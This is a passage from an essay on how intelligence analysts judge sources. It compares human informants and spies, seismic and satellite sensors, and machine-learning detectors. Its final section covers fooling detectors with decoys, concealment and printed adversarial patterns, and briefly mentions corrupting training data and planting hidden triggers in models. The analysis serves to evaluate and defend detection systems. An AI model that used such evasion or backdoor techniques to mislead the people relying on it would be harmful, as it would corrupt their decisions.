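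In "Against Gullibility" (1994), Elizabeth Fricker asked more of the hearer than Coady did. She argued that the hearer should assess whether the speaker is sincere and competent on the subject. People mostly do this without noticing, from how someone talks and whether the story is consistent. The analyst can't assess the clerk this way, but the case officer can. The analyst is relying on the officer's word about the clerk, and she has ordinary grounds for trusting a colleague whose work she knows and whom she can telephone. So a report from an unnamed source meets Fricker's standard only if someone in the chain assessed the source properly and passed on the result.

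Goldman, the founder of reliabilism, asked in 2001 how a novice could choose between two experts who disagree. She could compare their arguments, see whom other experts support, look at credentials, ask whether either expert has something to gain, or check their track records. He thought track records might often be her best evidence. A novice who can't follow an astronomer's calculation of an eclipse can still see whether it happens on the predicted day. The analyst can make a similar check on the launcher, but not on the ship.

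Ordinary testimony also has an advantage over a flag when the event is rare. Hume argued that the less likely an event is, the stronger the testimony for it has to be. Richard Price, who had arranged the publication of Bayes's theorem, replied in 1767 that we readily believe a newspaper's report of a lottery result, however unlikely that result was.

Suppose a lottery has a million tickets, and the paper prints the winning number correctly 99% of the time. When it makes a mistake, it is equally likely to print any of the other 999,999 numbers, so the chance that it prints the number of a given losing ticket is about one in 100 million. The likelihood ratio is about 99 million, and the ticket whose number is printed is 99% likely to have won. But a machine that sorted tickets into winners and losers with the same 99% accuracy would flag about 10,000 losing tickets.

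A flag on a launcher scene is like the sorting machine's output, while the clerk's report is more like the newspaper's. An honestly confused clerk would have been unlikely to name this ship, this night and a fishing boat that other records place nearby. Such details protect the analyst only against honest mistakes, because a liar can choose what details to include.

### Penkovsky's manuals

Colonel Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer, spied for the West from August 1960 to August 1962. Helms (1963), in *The Essential Facts of the Penkovskiy Case*, reported that he had supplied about 5,000 pages of Russian documents, over 90% of them on military subjects. Helms, who ran the CIA's secret operations, also described how the agency had satisfied itself about him. Officers questioned Penkovsky in three long series of meetings outside the Soviet Union, and he responded in some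 manner to every question. They also knew that his motive was bitterness at having risen no higher than colonel, possibly because his father had served with the White Army during the Revolution.

The CIA put Penkovsky's information in one compartment, IRONBARK, and his identity in another, CHICKADEE. Only the president, two cabinet secretaries and a few senior CIA officials could read CHICKADEE. Sidney Graybeal, then the CIA's chief missile analyst, explained this arrangement in an interview that the National Security Archive published. Most IRONBARK readers were in the same position as the analyst with the clerk's report, but Graybeal knew much more. He recalled in the same interview that he read the raw reports as they came in and helped draft the questions for Penkovsky.

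When the Soviet Union shipped missiles to Cuba in 1962, Graybeal first had to rely on informants he knew far less about. He recalled about a thousand reports of missiles on the move there. Most could have described short air-defence missiles, but five worried him. One described a long trailer under canvas that passed through a town at night and had to back up because it could not get round a corner. A trailer carrying an air-defence missile would have had no trouble. The agency used those five reports to decide where a U-2 spy plane should look. This was tipping and cueing, and it depended on the informants' descriptions, because Graybeal could not have picked out the five from a thousand flags labelled only "missile".

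In mid-October the plane photographed long objects under canvas. Their length matched an SS-3 missile with its nose cone on, or an SS-4 without one. Graybeal knew from Penkovsky and others that crews normally fitted the nose cone later, so he judged that these were SS-4s, which could reach Washington. President Kennedy first asked how soon the missiles could be fired. Graybeal answered mainly from Penkovsky's field manuals, which described how a crew raises a missile, fuels it and spins up its gyroscopes. He also told Kennedy that nobody knew what condition the missiles were in after the sea voyage, according to the National Security Archive interview.

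The CIA's *Joint Evaluation of Soviet Missile Threat in Cuba* (1962), dated 18 October, estimated that crews could launch within 18 hours of a decision. Nine days later, *Supplement 7 to Joint Evaluation of Soviet Missile Threat in Cuba* (1962) put the time at six to eight hours. Both documents bear the IRONBARK marking, and the CIA's *Cuban Missile Crisis 1962*, a collection of papers from the crisis, notes that many of the missile evaluations draw on IRONBARK material.

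Penkovsky is probably the best example of a source who deserved trust from readers who didn't know his name. But he supports the analogy less than he seems to, because much of what he delivered was explanation. With one of his manuals, an analyst could work out from a photograph what a missile crew was doing. According to *Penkovskiy's Legacy and Strategic Research* (Parkinson, 1972), his material still helped in August 1968, five years after his death. Other sources reported SS-4 crews doing work that it described, so the CIA could tell, without taking Penkovsky's word for it, that some of the missiles were at higher readiness during the invasion of Czechoslovakia.

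Authentic documents can still mislead. One of the top-secret articles Penkovsky photographed called for nuclear strikes so heavy that Soviet ground forces would only have to march through the rubble. Parkinson found just two other writers in the collection who agreed, and senior officers soon argued against it. An analyst who had only that article, and saw that its source had the highest possible rating, could have badly misjudged Soviet plans.

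Graybeal also gave Penkovsky's reports on intercontinental missiles, which were secondhand, less weight than the manuals. Late in the operation, Graybeal and a colleague noticed that some reports had become less useful and less unusual. They warned the officer in charge that the Soviets might have discovered Penkovsky and be feeding him false material. Graybeal said that hindsight proved them right. According to Helms's memo, however, there was no evidence of deception in the case, so they may have been right that Penkovsky was in danger even if none of his reports was false.

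### A hundred reports from CURVEBALL

An Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed CURVEBALL, who had defected to Germany, claimed that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. German intelligence controlled him and passed his information to the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). The DIA sent out almost 100 of his reports between January 2000 and September 2001, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that Iraq possessed biological weapons. The CIA data behind that claim relied mainly on CURVEBALL, according to the National Security Archive's summary of two official investigations. The laboratories did not exist, and in 2011 he told The Guardian that he had made them up.

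President Bush appointed the Silberman-Robb Commission to find out why the intelligence on Iraq had been wrong. In 2005 the commission reported that the DIA had not even tried to validate CURVEBALL, which it called a major failure. It also found that analysts working on Iraq's weapons had discounted signs of trouble that appeared well before the intelligence agencies' joint estimate of October 2002. In May 2000 a Defense Department officer on loan to the CIA met CURVEBALL once and found that he spoke excellent English, although the Germans had been refusing further meetings partly on the ground that he spoke none.

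The commission also described a check that analysts made and then discounted. CURVEBALL had said that trailers drove in and out of a particular building, but satellite images showed a wall in the way. A source should lose credibility when one of his claims fails a test, but the analysts trusted CURVEBALL enough to suppose that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive them.

His German handlers later told the Los Angeles Times that his information was often vague and mostly second-hand, and that they had made clear they could not verify it. They said this after the invasion, when they had good reason to shift the blame. But if their account is right, the people who met him had doubts that did not reach the people who used his reports. McLaughlin, then the CIA's deputy director, said he did not know before Powell's speech that some of the material in it came from a likely fabricator, although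 testimony to the commission suggested otherwise.

A source's track record depends on whether his reports proved true, and hardly anyone had established that for this source's hundred reports. An agency could easily make the same mistake with a model, treating the number of detections as evidence of accuracy. For example, a company might sell detections to the agency, and a collection office might forward them to an analyst who assumes that one or the other has tested them. After a year, the model could seem well established because it has supplied thousands of flags, even though nobody has boarded a ship to check whether a flag was correct.

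### The report the experts never saw

On 11 September 2002, Britain's Secret Intelligence Service (SIS) issued a report from a new source on Iraq's production of chemical and biological weapons. The government was drafting a public dossier on those weapons. Brian Jones and his colleagues in the Defence Intelligence Staff, who were experts on the subject, thought the draft was too certain about current production, given the intelligence they had seen. Their superiors had read the new report and believed it justified the certainty.

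SIS had restricted the report to a few senior readers to protect its source, so Jones and his staff never saw it. The Iraq Inquiry quotes Lord Butler's earlier review, which found that Jones and his staff were among "the few people" able to judge the report's technical significance. SIS's own technical experts took the preliminary view that the report should be issued as coming from a new source. Twelve days before the dossier appeared, the head of SIS told Prime Minister Tony Blair that the source "remained unproven", The Independent reported.

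The Iraq Inquiry (2016) also describes questions SIS received in early October about a further report, dated 23 September, that mentioned glass containers. Chemical munitions don't usually have glass containers, but the popular film *The Rock* had shown nerve agent in glass beads. SIS had noticed the resemblance and intended to pursue it. The resemblance didn't prove the report false, since there were some precedents for glass. But anyone familiar with chemical weapons could raise the point without knowing who the source was.

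After the war, SIS interviewed the man who had supposedly supplied the material, and he denied having done so. SIS withdrew the reports on 29 July 2003 because it no longer believed in the chain of sources, though it wrote in its memorandum that this did not "necessarily invalidate their contents". The Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, October 2002 to March 2003* recounts that the memorandum went to most of the original readers but not to the prime minister's office, and that Blair and his defence secretary, Geoff Hoon, learned of the withdrawal only through Butler's review, which began in February 2004.

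SIS was right that a withdrawn report may still be true, but without the source, the reader has no more reason to believe it than he had before it arrived. The same would be true of the ship model's flags if engineers discovered that it had learned to recognise radio replies to patrol boats. Some of the ships it flagged would still be smugglers, but the agency would have to find everyone who had relied on any of its flags.

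Butler accepted that SIS had good reason to protect its source, but thought senior managers should have arranged for the defence experts to see the report, according to the Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*. The same lesson seems right for models that companies want to keep secret. An agency can let a vendor withhold the weights and still insist on running the model on the agency's own test scenes.

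Jones could have looked for chemical mistakes in the report, as others did with the glass. A naval expert can't check the machine's flag on the ship in the same way, because without an attribution he has only a score.

### The clerk against the model

A model has no personal motive, such as money or a visa, to invent a transfer of cargo, so it doesn't pose the danger that CURVEBALL did. The people around it still have motives. Its vendor wants the contract renewed, and a smuggler may try to fool it. An agent's motives can also help his officer judge his reports. If the clerk hates the ship's owner, the officer knows which of the clerk's reports to doubt. Analysts cannot predict a model's mistakes in this way.

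The clerk has better access to what the analyst wants to know because he saw crates, while the antenna received only radar pulses and radio signals, which may or may not depend on what a crew is doing with its cargo. An expert can assess that connection without understanding the model, just as an officer can ask whether an agent was in the room. A good agent also separates what he saw from what he heard, and Penkovsky's reports let Graybeal make that distinction. A model's score of 0.9, however, looks the same whether the recording resembles thousands in its training data or none.

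Officers can ask the clerk how he knows, and his answer may lead them to the fishing boat's crew. But they may meet him only a few times a year, and every question reveals something about what the agency wants. Engineers can run the ship model on ten thousand altered recordings in an afternoon, without endangering anyone or getting answers tailored to what they hope to hear. An agency gets this advantage only if it runs such tests.

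Models can also have much longer records. If the agency has checked ten of the clerk's reports and nine were right, his true accuracy could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. Those nine may also have been about sailing times, which are easier to learn than secret cargo. Navies found smugglers on 45 of the 60 flagged ships they boarded, which puts the ship model's accuracy between about 62% and 85% if those 60 were a fair sample. The agency can collect thousands of scored cases for the launcher model, more than any agent could supply in a lifetime.

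Only the Germans could question CURVEBALL regularly, and American analysts had to rely on the reports they received. An ally willing to share a ship-detection model could send a copy, and the agency's engineers could start testing it the same day. They would probably learn more about its error rate than the DIA learned about CURVEBALL's.

The clerk who reported the crates knows how he learned about them, and his case officer can usually follow his account. The analyst isn't told, but in an emergency her superiors could give her access to the compartment that holds this information. A higher clearance would not help her learn why the model flagged this ship, because nobody can follow the model's computation.

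## Technical collection whose processing analysts cannot follow

Long before machine learning, intelligence agencies relied on machines that most of their analysts didn't understand. An all-source analyst may write that a country tested a 20-kiloton warhead, or that a missile launched at noon, because she read it in a technical report. She has probably never seen the underlying seismic or infrared signals, and she couldn't have interpreted them herself. People who want to use unexplained detections can ask why she should treat a machine-learning model any differently.

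This comparison is closer than the one with the clerk in the port, because neither a seismometer nor a model has a stake in the outcome. Whether it supports acting on a model's detections depends on why people were right to trust the older machines.

### From a tremor to a yield

If a country explodes a nuclear device underground, seismometers thousands of kilometres away record a small wiggle mixed with noise from wind, traffic and ocean waves. Software removes most of the noise by keeping only the frequencies an engineer has chosen. Specialists then work out where the waves came from, using their arrival times at several stations and tables of how fast waves travel through each layer of the Earth. They also have to decide whether the source was an earthquake. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, while an earthquake is a slip along a fault, so the two produce different mixtures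 of waves.

Next, the specialists calculate a magnitude from the height of the wiggle at each station, correct it for distance, and average the results. If noise hid the signal at some stations and they simply leave those out, the average will be too high. Finally, they convert the magnitude into a yield, the energy of the explosion in kilotons of TNT, with a formula of this form:

magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield)

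Seismologists find a and b by fitting the formula to explosions of known yield. Commonly used values are a = 3.92 and b = 0.81 for the American test site in Nevada, and a = 4.45 and b = 0.75 for the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan. With these values, a magnitude of 6.1 means about 490 kilotons in Nevada but about 160 in Kazakhstan. The yields differ because hotter rock deep under Nevada absorbs more of the seismic waves.

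A treaty signed in 1974 limited nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and in the 1980s the US government said the Soviet Union had probably violated it. Many seismologists replied that the government's estimates did not allow enough for the difference in rock between the two countries' test sites. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site, which gave both sides a known yield to check their formulas against.

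Seismologists could find this problem because they knew what a and b depended on and so where the formula was likely to go wrong, but an all-source analyst who read "probably above 150 kilotons" could not have found it herself.

### Theory, calibration and agreement

Ratti quotes a strict definition of opacity that the philosopher Paul Humphreys gave in 2011. A process is essentially opaque to someone at a given time if her nature makes it impossible for her to know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process", meaning everything in it that bears on whether to believe the result. A large neural network is opaque in this sense, but the seismic chain is not, because a team of seismologists can collectively understand it.

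Analysts who trusted seismic reports were trusting people who understood how the machines worked, which is one way the precedent differs from the model. A computational reliabilist would reply that this doesn't matter as long as the results are reliable, and the history of the microscope gives this view some support.

Ian Hacking, another philosopher, thought in 1981 that people need theory to build a good microscope but not to use one. Biologists' belief in what they see through microscopes can't come from knowing the theory, because many know little optics, and people had been making discoveries with microscopes for two centuries before the physicist Ernst Abbe explained, in the 1870s, how diffraction forms the image.

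He described two other grounds for trust, one of which is calibration. Technicians draw a grid, label its squares with letters, shrink it photographically until it is too small to see with the naked eye, and deposit metal along the lines. The microscope shows the same grid and letters, which the technicians know are there because they made them.

The other is agreement between instruments. Electron microscopes showed small dark bodies in blood platelets that the microscope itself might have produced. Fluorescence microscopes, which rely on quite different physics, showed them in the same places in the same cells. Hacking thought it would be a preposterous coincidence if two unrelated processes produced the same false picture. Missile-warning officers reason similarly when they compare an infrared satellite's report with radar.

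An agency that tests the launcher model on its own army's trucks is using something like Hacking's grid. It could also test the emissions model by transferring cargo between two of its own ships at night. Success with the grid is a good reason to trust the microscope with a blood cell, because light from both passes through the lens in the same way. But nobody has a comparable reason to think that a model that flags the agency's own crews will also flag smugglers. An agency can calibrate a model without much theory, but theory helps it judge which other cases the calibration covers.

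### The double flash

On 22 September 1979 an American satellite, Vela 6911, recorded what looked like a nuclear explosion somewhere around the South Atlantic. It carried two light sensors called bhangmeters. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere gives off a brief, intense flash and then a longer one. This happens because the shock wave heats the surrounding air until it blocks the fireball's light, and more light escapes as the air cools. In this case, physical theory explained why a double flash would indicate a nuclear explosion.

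Vela satellites had detected 41 earlier double flashes, 12 of them with this satellite, and later data had confirmed a nuclear explosion every time, according to the National Security Archive's *The Vela Incident* (2006). That record gives 95% confidence that at least 93% of such detections are right. Lightning, cosmic particles and sunlight had triggered the sensors hundreds of thousands of times, but Guy Barasch of the Los Alamos laboratory concluded that nobody would confuse these signals with a nuclear explosion, whose light he called "unmistakable".

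Even so, the record left room for doubt. Real flashes had become rarer, since by 1979 only China was still openly testing in the atmosphere, while lightning was just as common. If 300,000 false triggers had never produced a false double flash, the rule of three would still allow up to three in the next 300,000. Because secret nuclear tests are also rare, even that low rate could matter when judging whether a detection was real.

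The choice of reference class also mattered because this detection differed from the others. The two bhangmeters were not equally sensitive, but specialists expected the ratio between their readings to stay the same from one explosion to the next. In the second flash, the ratio differed from the expected one. Light from the distant Earth should reach both sensors alike, but something within a few metres of the satellite could look much brighter to one than to the other.

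President Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, appointed a panel of eight outside scientists, led by Jack Ruina of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to examine the signal. In May 1980 the panel concluded that the signal "was probably not from a nuclear event" and was more likely one of the "zoo events", a name for signals that nobody had explained. It suggested that a small meteoroid had hit the satellite and knocked off particles, which reflected sunlight into the sensors. One member, Wolfgang Panofsky, later called the panel's conclusion a "scotch verdict", meaning not proven.

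Another member, the physicist Richard Garwin, wrote in October 1979 that he would bet two to one on an explosion. He later signed the panel's conclusions, and Burr and Cohen (2016), in *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event*, write that it is still not known exactly why or when he changed his mind.

### The case against the meteoroid

Many government scientists rejected the panel's explanation. Two researchers at SRI International, a contractor, calculated that scenarios with two meteoroids would produce such a signal once in a billion years, though they had too little time to reach firm conclusions about other scenarios. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) built on their work and put the probability that a single meteoroid had caused the signal at less than one in 100 billion.

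These numbers are less decisive than they seem. They are evidence against specific meteoroid explanations, but the panel had also allowed for causes nobody had thought of. Analysts also had to compare the meteoroid with the alternative, that a country had secretly exploded a bomb and left no debris anyone could confirm. That was unlikely too, though surely not by a factor of 100 billion.

Knowledge of the sensors was more useful. Mission Research Corporation, an Air Force contractor, thought an explosion was much more likely than any other cause and suggested that a malfunction might explain the odd ratio. G. H. Mauth of the Sandia laboratory disputed the malfunction, citing laser calibration tests of the sensors, but agreed that the signal was fully consistent with a small nuclear explosion.

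Wright and De Geer (2017) reopened the question in *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*, using declassified documents and newer data on dust in space. They found that the two sensors' readings had diverged during the second flash of every confirmed explosion that the Vela satellites detected. In the 1979 event, the divergence began earlier. They attribute this to the satellite's age and note that it also behaved abnormally in later system tests. Burr and Cohen put the satellite more than two years past its design lifetime. Wright and De Geer also argue that a collision would have thrown much of the debris out of the sensors' view, because solar panels covered most of the satellite's surface.

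The search for other evidence was inconclusive. Aircraft found no radioactive debris, and a report of fallout in New Zealand rainwater was a false alarm. A professor reported radioactive iodine in the thyroids of sheep slaughtered in Melbourne that November. Two scientists at the Arecibo observatory in Puerto Rico had recorded a disturbance in the upper atmosphere moving north, an unusual direction, and the DIA put the chance of such a coincidence at 2% or less. But people searched a lot of data. If they checked 20 unrelated sources, each with a 2% chance of containing a suspicious coincidence, they would find at least one about a third of the time. The DIA admitted that the possible corroborating signals were weak, noisy or poorly understood.

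Jack Varona, a senior DIA official, thought the best evidence was underwater sound that the Naval Research Laboratory had traced to the area of the Prince Edward Islands, south-east of South Africa. According to a State Department memorandum that Burr and Cohen published, he said these signals were "unique to nuclear shots in a maritime environment". The laboratory's report was still secret when Burr and Cohen wrote.

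Even the flash's estimated location depended on assumptions about instruments. In a note held by the Wilson Center (2019), a member of the Ruina panel explained that the flash was placed in the South Atlantic because other satellites, whose fields of view covered the alternatives, had not detected it. But two satellites of another type, which could receive signals from the South Atlantic, had not detected it either. A Los Alamos scientist suggested that the explosion might have been outside their view, or that clouds had dimmed it below their thresholds. If clouds could hide a flash from a sensor, the other satellites' failure to detect it was slightly weaker evidence of its location.

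Politics may also have affected the result. If Israel had tested a bomb, Carter would have faced demands for sanctions six months after he had brokered its peace treaty with Egypt. Varona called the Ruina report a "whitewash, due to political considerations". Press had limited the panel to technical questions, which kept politics out of its discussions but also focused it on natural causes and false alarms.

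US agencies never agreed on the cause, as Cohen and Burr noted after a 2019 conference with former officials. Cohen and Burr favour the explanation that it was a nuclear test, as do Wright and De Geer, and their case now looks stronger than the panel's.

Both sides could argue about specifics because they understood the instrument. The panel could point to the ratio, Mauth to the lasers, and almost forty years later two researchers could draw conclusions from the position of the solar panels. If a learned model had processed the sensor data and output only "nuclear explosion, 0.97", nobody would have known that this detection was unusual.

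That understanding did not necessarily lead to a better answer. If the later analyses are right, Carter would have done better to trust the record of 41 out of 41 than his panel. Knowing how an instrument can fail also helps people explain away results they don't want.

### Two comrades or two ships

In signals intelligence, physics explains how an antenna receives a message, but not how people turn the message into a report. North Vietnamese boats attacked an American destroyer in the Gulf of Tonkin on 2 August 1964. Two days later, that ship and another destroyer reported a second attack. *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, by the NSA historian Robert Hanyok, reconstructs what the agency intercepted that night and concludes that the second attack never happened.

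American operators had picked up the first part of a coded North Vietnamese message. Its phrase *hanh quan* can mean either a military operation or a long movement, such as a voyage. A Marine listening post at Phu Bai read it as an operation and added that the target was the American patrol, though the message named no target. The post sent this out with the highest urgency. A Navy post in the Philippines thought the same message concerned refuelling and gave it a lower priority, so its version arrived about two hours after the destroyers had stopped shooting. Captain John Herrick, who commanded the patrol, had no way to know that the attack in the first report was an interpretation.

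The boats in the message were taking part in a salvage operation. At about the moment the destroyers opened fire, Phu Bai reported that a tug was towing the two torpedo boats. It had earlier reported that one of them was preparing to attack.

President Johnson had approved air strikes by 2 p.m. in Washington, but Herrick's own doubts about the attack were reaching the Pentagon. About half an hour later, the NSA issued a translation in which a North Vietnamese station reported shooting down two planes and said "we had sacrificed two ships". Officials took this for the enemy's account of the battle. It supplied two of the five pieces of evidence that convinced Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and the military chiefs that the attack had happened.

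Hanyok found several faults in this translation. The Navy post's version had "comrades" where the NSA's had "ships". Someone at the NSA had also joined two separate messages, the second of which had its own file number. The Vietnamese had prepared the first message for transmission only an hour after the shooting began. Because someone had to write, encrypt and relay it, its contents probably dated from around the first shots or earlier. The NSA's translation omitted the times of preparation and interception, so readers in Washington saw only that it had arrived after the battle.

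The agency also left nearly 90% of the relevant intercepts out of its summaries. Hanyok doesn't think anyone manufactured evidence, but he argues that officials received only what supported the Navy's claim. In NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), Louis Giles, the agency's policy director, accepted Hanyok's argument that there was no attack but challenged some of his other statements. Hanyok replied in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"* (2006).

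The destroyers' sonar was just as wrong as the translation, but people discovered its error much sooner. The ships reported more than two dozen torpedoes. Herrick and his officers eventually noticed that a new report came whenever a destroyer turned sharply. The rudders were reflecting noise from the ships' own propellers. The officers could recognise this because they knew what sonar responds to and could compare the alarms with their ships' movements.

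Nobody in Washington could do the same with the translation, because its readers didn't have the messages, the rival version or the times. Hanyok needed 122 intelligence products and much other material to trace the translation's errors, and the original Vietnamese text had disappeared. His study appeared in a classified journal in early 2001, and the National Security Archive says senior officials then tried to block its release.

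An agency that uses learned models can avoid part of this problem by saving each input and the exact version of the model, so that engineers can reproduce any detection. But reproducing a score won't show them where the computation went wrong, the way finding "comrades" showed Hanyok where the error was. It could help them check steps that people add afterwards. If a report says the ship was smuggling, but the model has only ever scored unusual emissions, somebody can find out who changed the wording.

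### More pictures of the same trucks

In 2002 American analysts concluded that Iraq had started making chemical weapons again. The Silberman-Robb Commission traced this conclusion mainly to satellite images of tanker trucks at ammunition depots. Iraq had regularly used these "Samarra"-type trucks to move chemical weapons in the 1980s. From March 2002 analysts seemed to see more and more of the trucks at suspect sites. They inferred that Iraq was moving chemical weapons in large numbers, that its army must already have them, and that its factories must therefore be making them again.

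After the war, inspectors found no such production. A review of images from one of the most suspicious sites, the Al Musayyib barracks, concluded that the activity there had been conventional maintenance and logistics. The commission suggested that analysts should have considered whether the trucks were there to carry water or fight fires.

Part of the apparent increase in trucks may have come from the Americans taking more pictures. Collection of images on Iraq's suspected weapons programmes more than doubled in 2001 and 2002, and expanded coverage began in March 2002, when analysts also started to notice the extra trucks. If a tanker stands at a depot one day in ten, then on average ten daily pictures will show it once and 25 will show it two or three times, though nothing at the depot has changed.

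At sites that satellites had photographed regularly, analysts could have corrected for this by dividing the number of sightings by the number of pictures. They could not do so at Al Musayyib, which had no regular coverage before March 2002 and so no record of normal activity to compare with. According to the commission, not all analysts knew that the collection had changed.

The commission said only that the increase "may have been due, at least in part" to the extra pictures. One of its members, Walter Slocombe, later attributed the increase to more frequent surveillance without qualification, according to the Wilson Center's *The WMD Commission Report*. The commission's more cautious claim seems better supported, since nobody has shown how much of the increase the extra pictures explain.

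A learned model would be just as easy to misread in this way. If the agency photographs the launcher region twice as often, it will get about twice as many flags, even if the army hasn't moved any trucks and the model is performing exactly as its testers promised. An analyst who sees flags rise from 10,000 to 20,000 needs to know how many scenes the software examined, a number the software can easily record and report with the flags.

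### Older methods also learned from experience

Agencies have never had a collection system derived entirely from theory, so learned models are not unique in depending on correlations. Analysts had learned from past cases, much as a model would, to associate Samarra trucks with nerve gas, and the association misled them when the trucks were used for other purposes. The seismic formula also contains two fitted numbers, and specialists knew from earlier explosions what ratio to expect between the bhangmeter readings.

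But it matters how many fitted numbers there are and whether anyone knows what they stand for. Humphreys, as Ratti explains his view, contrasts neural networks with most scientific models, in which each element represents something in the world, as the seismic constants do. In a neural network, many units together represent a feature, each unit contributes to many features, and some features may match no human concept. An engineer can't look through these features for the one that will stop working when a manufacturer changes its radars.

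This matters most when conditions change. *Understanding AI-Enabled Outputs* advises analysts to distinguish statistical estimates, whether within the range of past data or beyond it, from predictions based on a mechanism. In familiar cases, a model may well give the better estimates. But a seismologist judging an explosion at a new site can use the geology to adjust the formula before anyone has measured a test there. An engineer applying a ship model to a new strait has no comparable way to adjust it, and may have to wait for results from navies boarding ships there.

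Ratti thinks Humphreys overstates the problem of opacity, because it hinders only some of what people want to do. Cancer researchers who can't turn a complex network into an account of how a tumour grows can still use it to sort tumours into types, because they can compare its results with clinical and laboratory measurements. This is close to London's argument about lithium, and it helps the analyst with the ship just as little, because she has no such independent measurements.

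The agency could still borrow from the bhangmeters by running two differently trained models on every recording and learning how their scores usually compare. If the two scores for this ship compared in an unusual way, the analyst would not know which was wrong, and two models trained on the same boardings could easily share a fault. But she would at least know to be careful about applying the usual record to this ship.

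## Deception aimed at the detector

Even two models that agree about the ship may be wrong if its captain knows what they respond to. The 45 smuggling crews that navies caught last year had probably never heard of the model, but this year's crews may have. Smugglers learn something from every boarding about what attracts a navy's attention, and the model's 75% record doesn't cover smugglers who have changed their habits as a result.

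A test measures how a detector performs on cases that nobody has arranged to make it fail. Suppose the launcher model misses 5% of launchers. If the misses depend on chance details, such as the angle of the sun, then 5% is a fair estimate for the next launcher. But if the model tends to miss launchers parked in a particular way, an army that discovers this can park all its launchers that way. The test result would then be nearly useless for predicting whether the model will detect the next launcher, even though it was accurate for the launchers tested. Drug trials, such as those of lithium, rarely have this problem because nobody chooses the patients' illnesses to make the drug fail.

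An adversary can change the scene without altering the model, either by concealing a real target so that it looks like empty ground or by placing a harmless decoy that looks like a target. An adversary with access to the training process can instead corrupt the data, which changes what the model learns, or plant a hidden trigger, which makes the model give a chosen answer to chosen inputs.

### Agents with excellent records

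During the Second World War, Britain's Security Service, MI5, controlled nearly all of the agents Germany thought it had in Britain. J. C. Masterman, an Oxford historian, chaired the committee that decided what these agents should report. In his account of this Double Cross system, written in 1945 and published in 1972, Masterman explains that the agents had to send a lot of true information so that the Germans would believe them later, when it mattered.

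The best known was Juan Pujol, a Spaniard codenamed GARBO, who invented a network of more than 20 sub-agents. In November 1942 he wrote to his German controllers that a convoy had left Scotland painted in Mediterranean colours. This was true, but MI5 made sure the letter arrived just after the Allies landed in North Africa. The Germans praised the report and regretted the delay. Three days after the Normandy landings in June 1944, GARBO told them that Normandy was a diversion and that the main attack would come near Calais. Germany kept strong forces around Calais for weeks and awarded him the Iron Cross that summer, though historians disagree about how much his message influenced the decision to keep the forces there.

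GARBO's German controllers could have calculated his accuracy correctly and still have been wrong to trust him in June 1944, because the people who chose his true reports also chose the false one. MI5 had to give away real information to build his record. A government that wants to fool a detector may not have to give away anything, because correct detections of ordinary smugglers will give the detector a good record anyway. The government only has to use deception when it ships the cargo it most wants to hide.

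A good record isn't always suspect, because few deceivers get feedback as good as Britain had. It could read many of Germany's secret messages and see which reports the Germans believed. But an adversary who obtains a copy of a detector, or trains a similar one, can test his disguises in private.

### Decoys among the launchers

Suppose the agency has the better launcher model, with a sensitivity of 95% and a false alarm rate of 0.01%. The army puts out 100 decoys, each in a separate scene, and the model classifies 80% of them as launchers. The army then conceals its real launchers well enough to cut the model's sensitivity to about 50%.

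| | Launchers flagged | Ordinary empty scenes flagged | Decoys flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deception | 95 | 100 | 0 | 49% |
| 100 decoys | 95 | 100 | 80 | 35% |
| 100 decoys and concealment | 50 | 100 | 80 | 22% |

The two figures in the test report still hold for undisguised launchers and ordinary empty scenes. Monitoring the number of flags may not expose the deception either. If the army used 56 decoys instead of 100, the model would flag about 45 of them, offsetting the 45 launchers it no longer finds. The total would stay at 195, but the share of correct flags would fall to 26%.

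An analyst can open all 230 images in the last case in less than eight hours, and she will reject most of the ordinary false alarms. The decoys are harder to reject because the army built them to look like launchers. If they fool her half the time and she makes no other mistakes, she will report 90 launchers, of which 50 are real. The launcher is then not much easier to check than the ship, because she can no longer reliably tell from the image whether a launcher is real.

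She would have to spend 460 hours opening about 14,000 unflagged scenes at random to have an even chance of finding at least one of the 50 launchers the model missed.

Armies use decoys like these. In August 2022 The Washington Post reported that Ukraine had built wooden replicas of HIMARS, a truck-mounted American rocket launcher, and that they had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles within a few weeks. The figure came from the Ukrainian side, which had an interest in exaggerating it. But an American diplomat told the paper that Russia had claimed to have hit more launchers than the United States had sent. The paper said Russian drones spotted the replicas and passed on their positions, so the replicas probably fooled the people watching the video along with any software.

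Other measures may fool only the software. Russia has laid car tyres over the wings of parked bombers, which some observers thought was protection against drones. A person looking at a picture of these bombers can still see that they are aircraft, but Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that computer vision models have difficulty recognising them. She gave no figures.

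A deceiver might not need to build anything. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) discusses synthetic pictures of HIMARS launchers that could mislead an opponent about the number and location of the launchers. Such pictures are a greater threat to an agency that collects images from social media than to one that uses its own satellites.

### What India learned from a photograph

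Concealment can work even when the other side knows where to look. In late 1995 American satellites photographed preparations for a nuclear test at Pokhran, in the Indian desert. The US ambassador, Frank Wisner, confronted Indian officials with the evidence, and India put off the test. By 1998 its engineers had a good idea of what had given them away, so they worked mostly at night and left the site looking undisturbed by morning. US intelligence gave no warning before India tested five devices on 11 and 13 May.

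Admiral David Jeremiah, who reviewed the failure for the CIA, blamed the concealment only in part. American officials had assumed that India's new government would show restraint, although it had mentioned nuclear weapons in its election platform. He also found that the agencies collected more images than their staff could read.

A detector would have eased the shortage of image readers, and its output would not have depended on opinions about Indian politics. But a detector trained on the 1995 images would have relied on the signs that India had since learned to hide. Wisner may well have been right to use the evidence in 1995, because doing so probably delayed a nuclear test by more than two years, but it also made the next set of images less informative.

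### Printed patterns on cars

Recent experiments have tried to measure how well physical deception works against detectors that view vehicles from above. In most of them, researchers use an algorithm to design a pattern that lowers a particular model's score, then print the pattern and photograph it with a vehicle.

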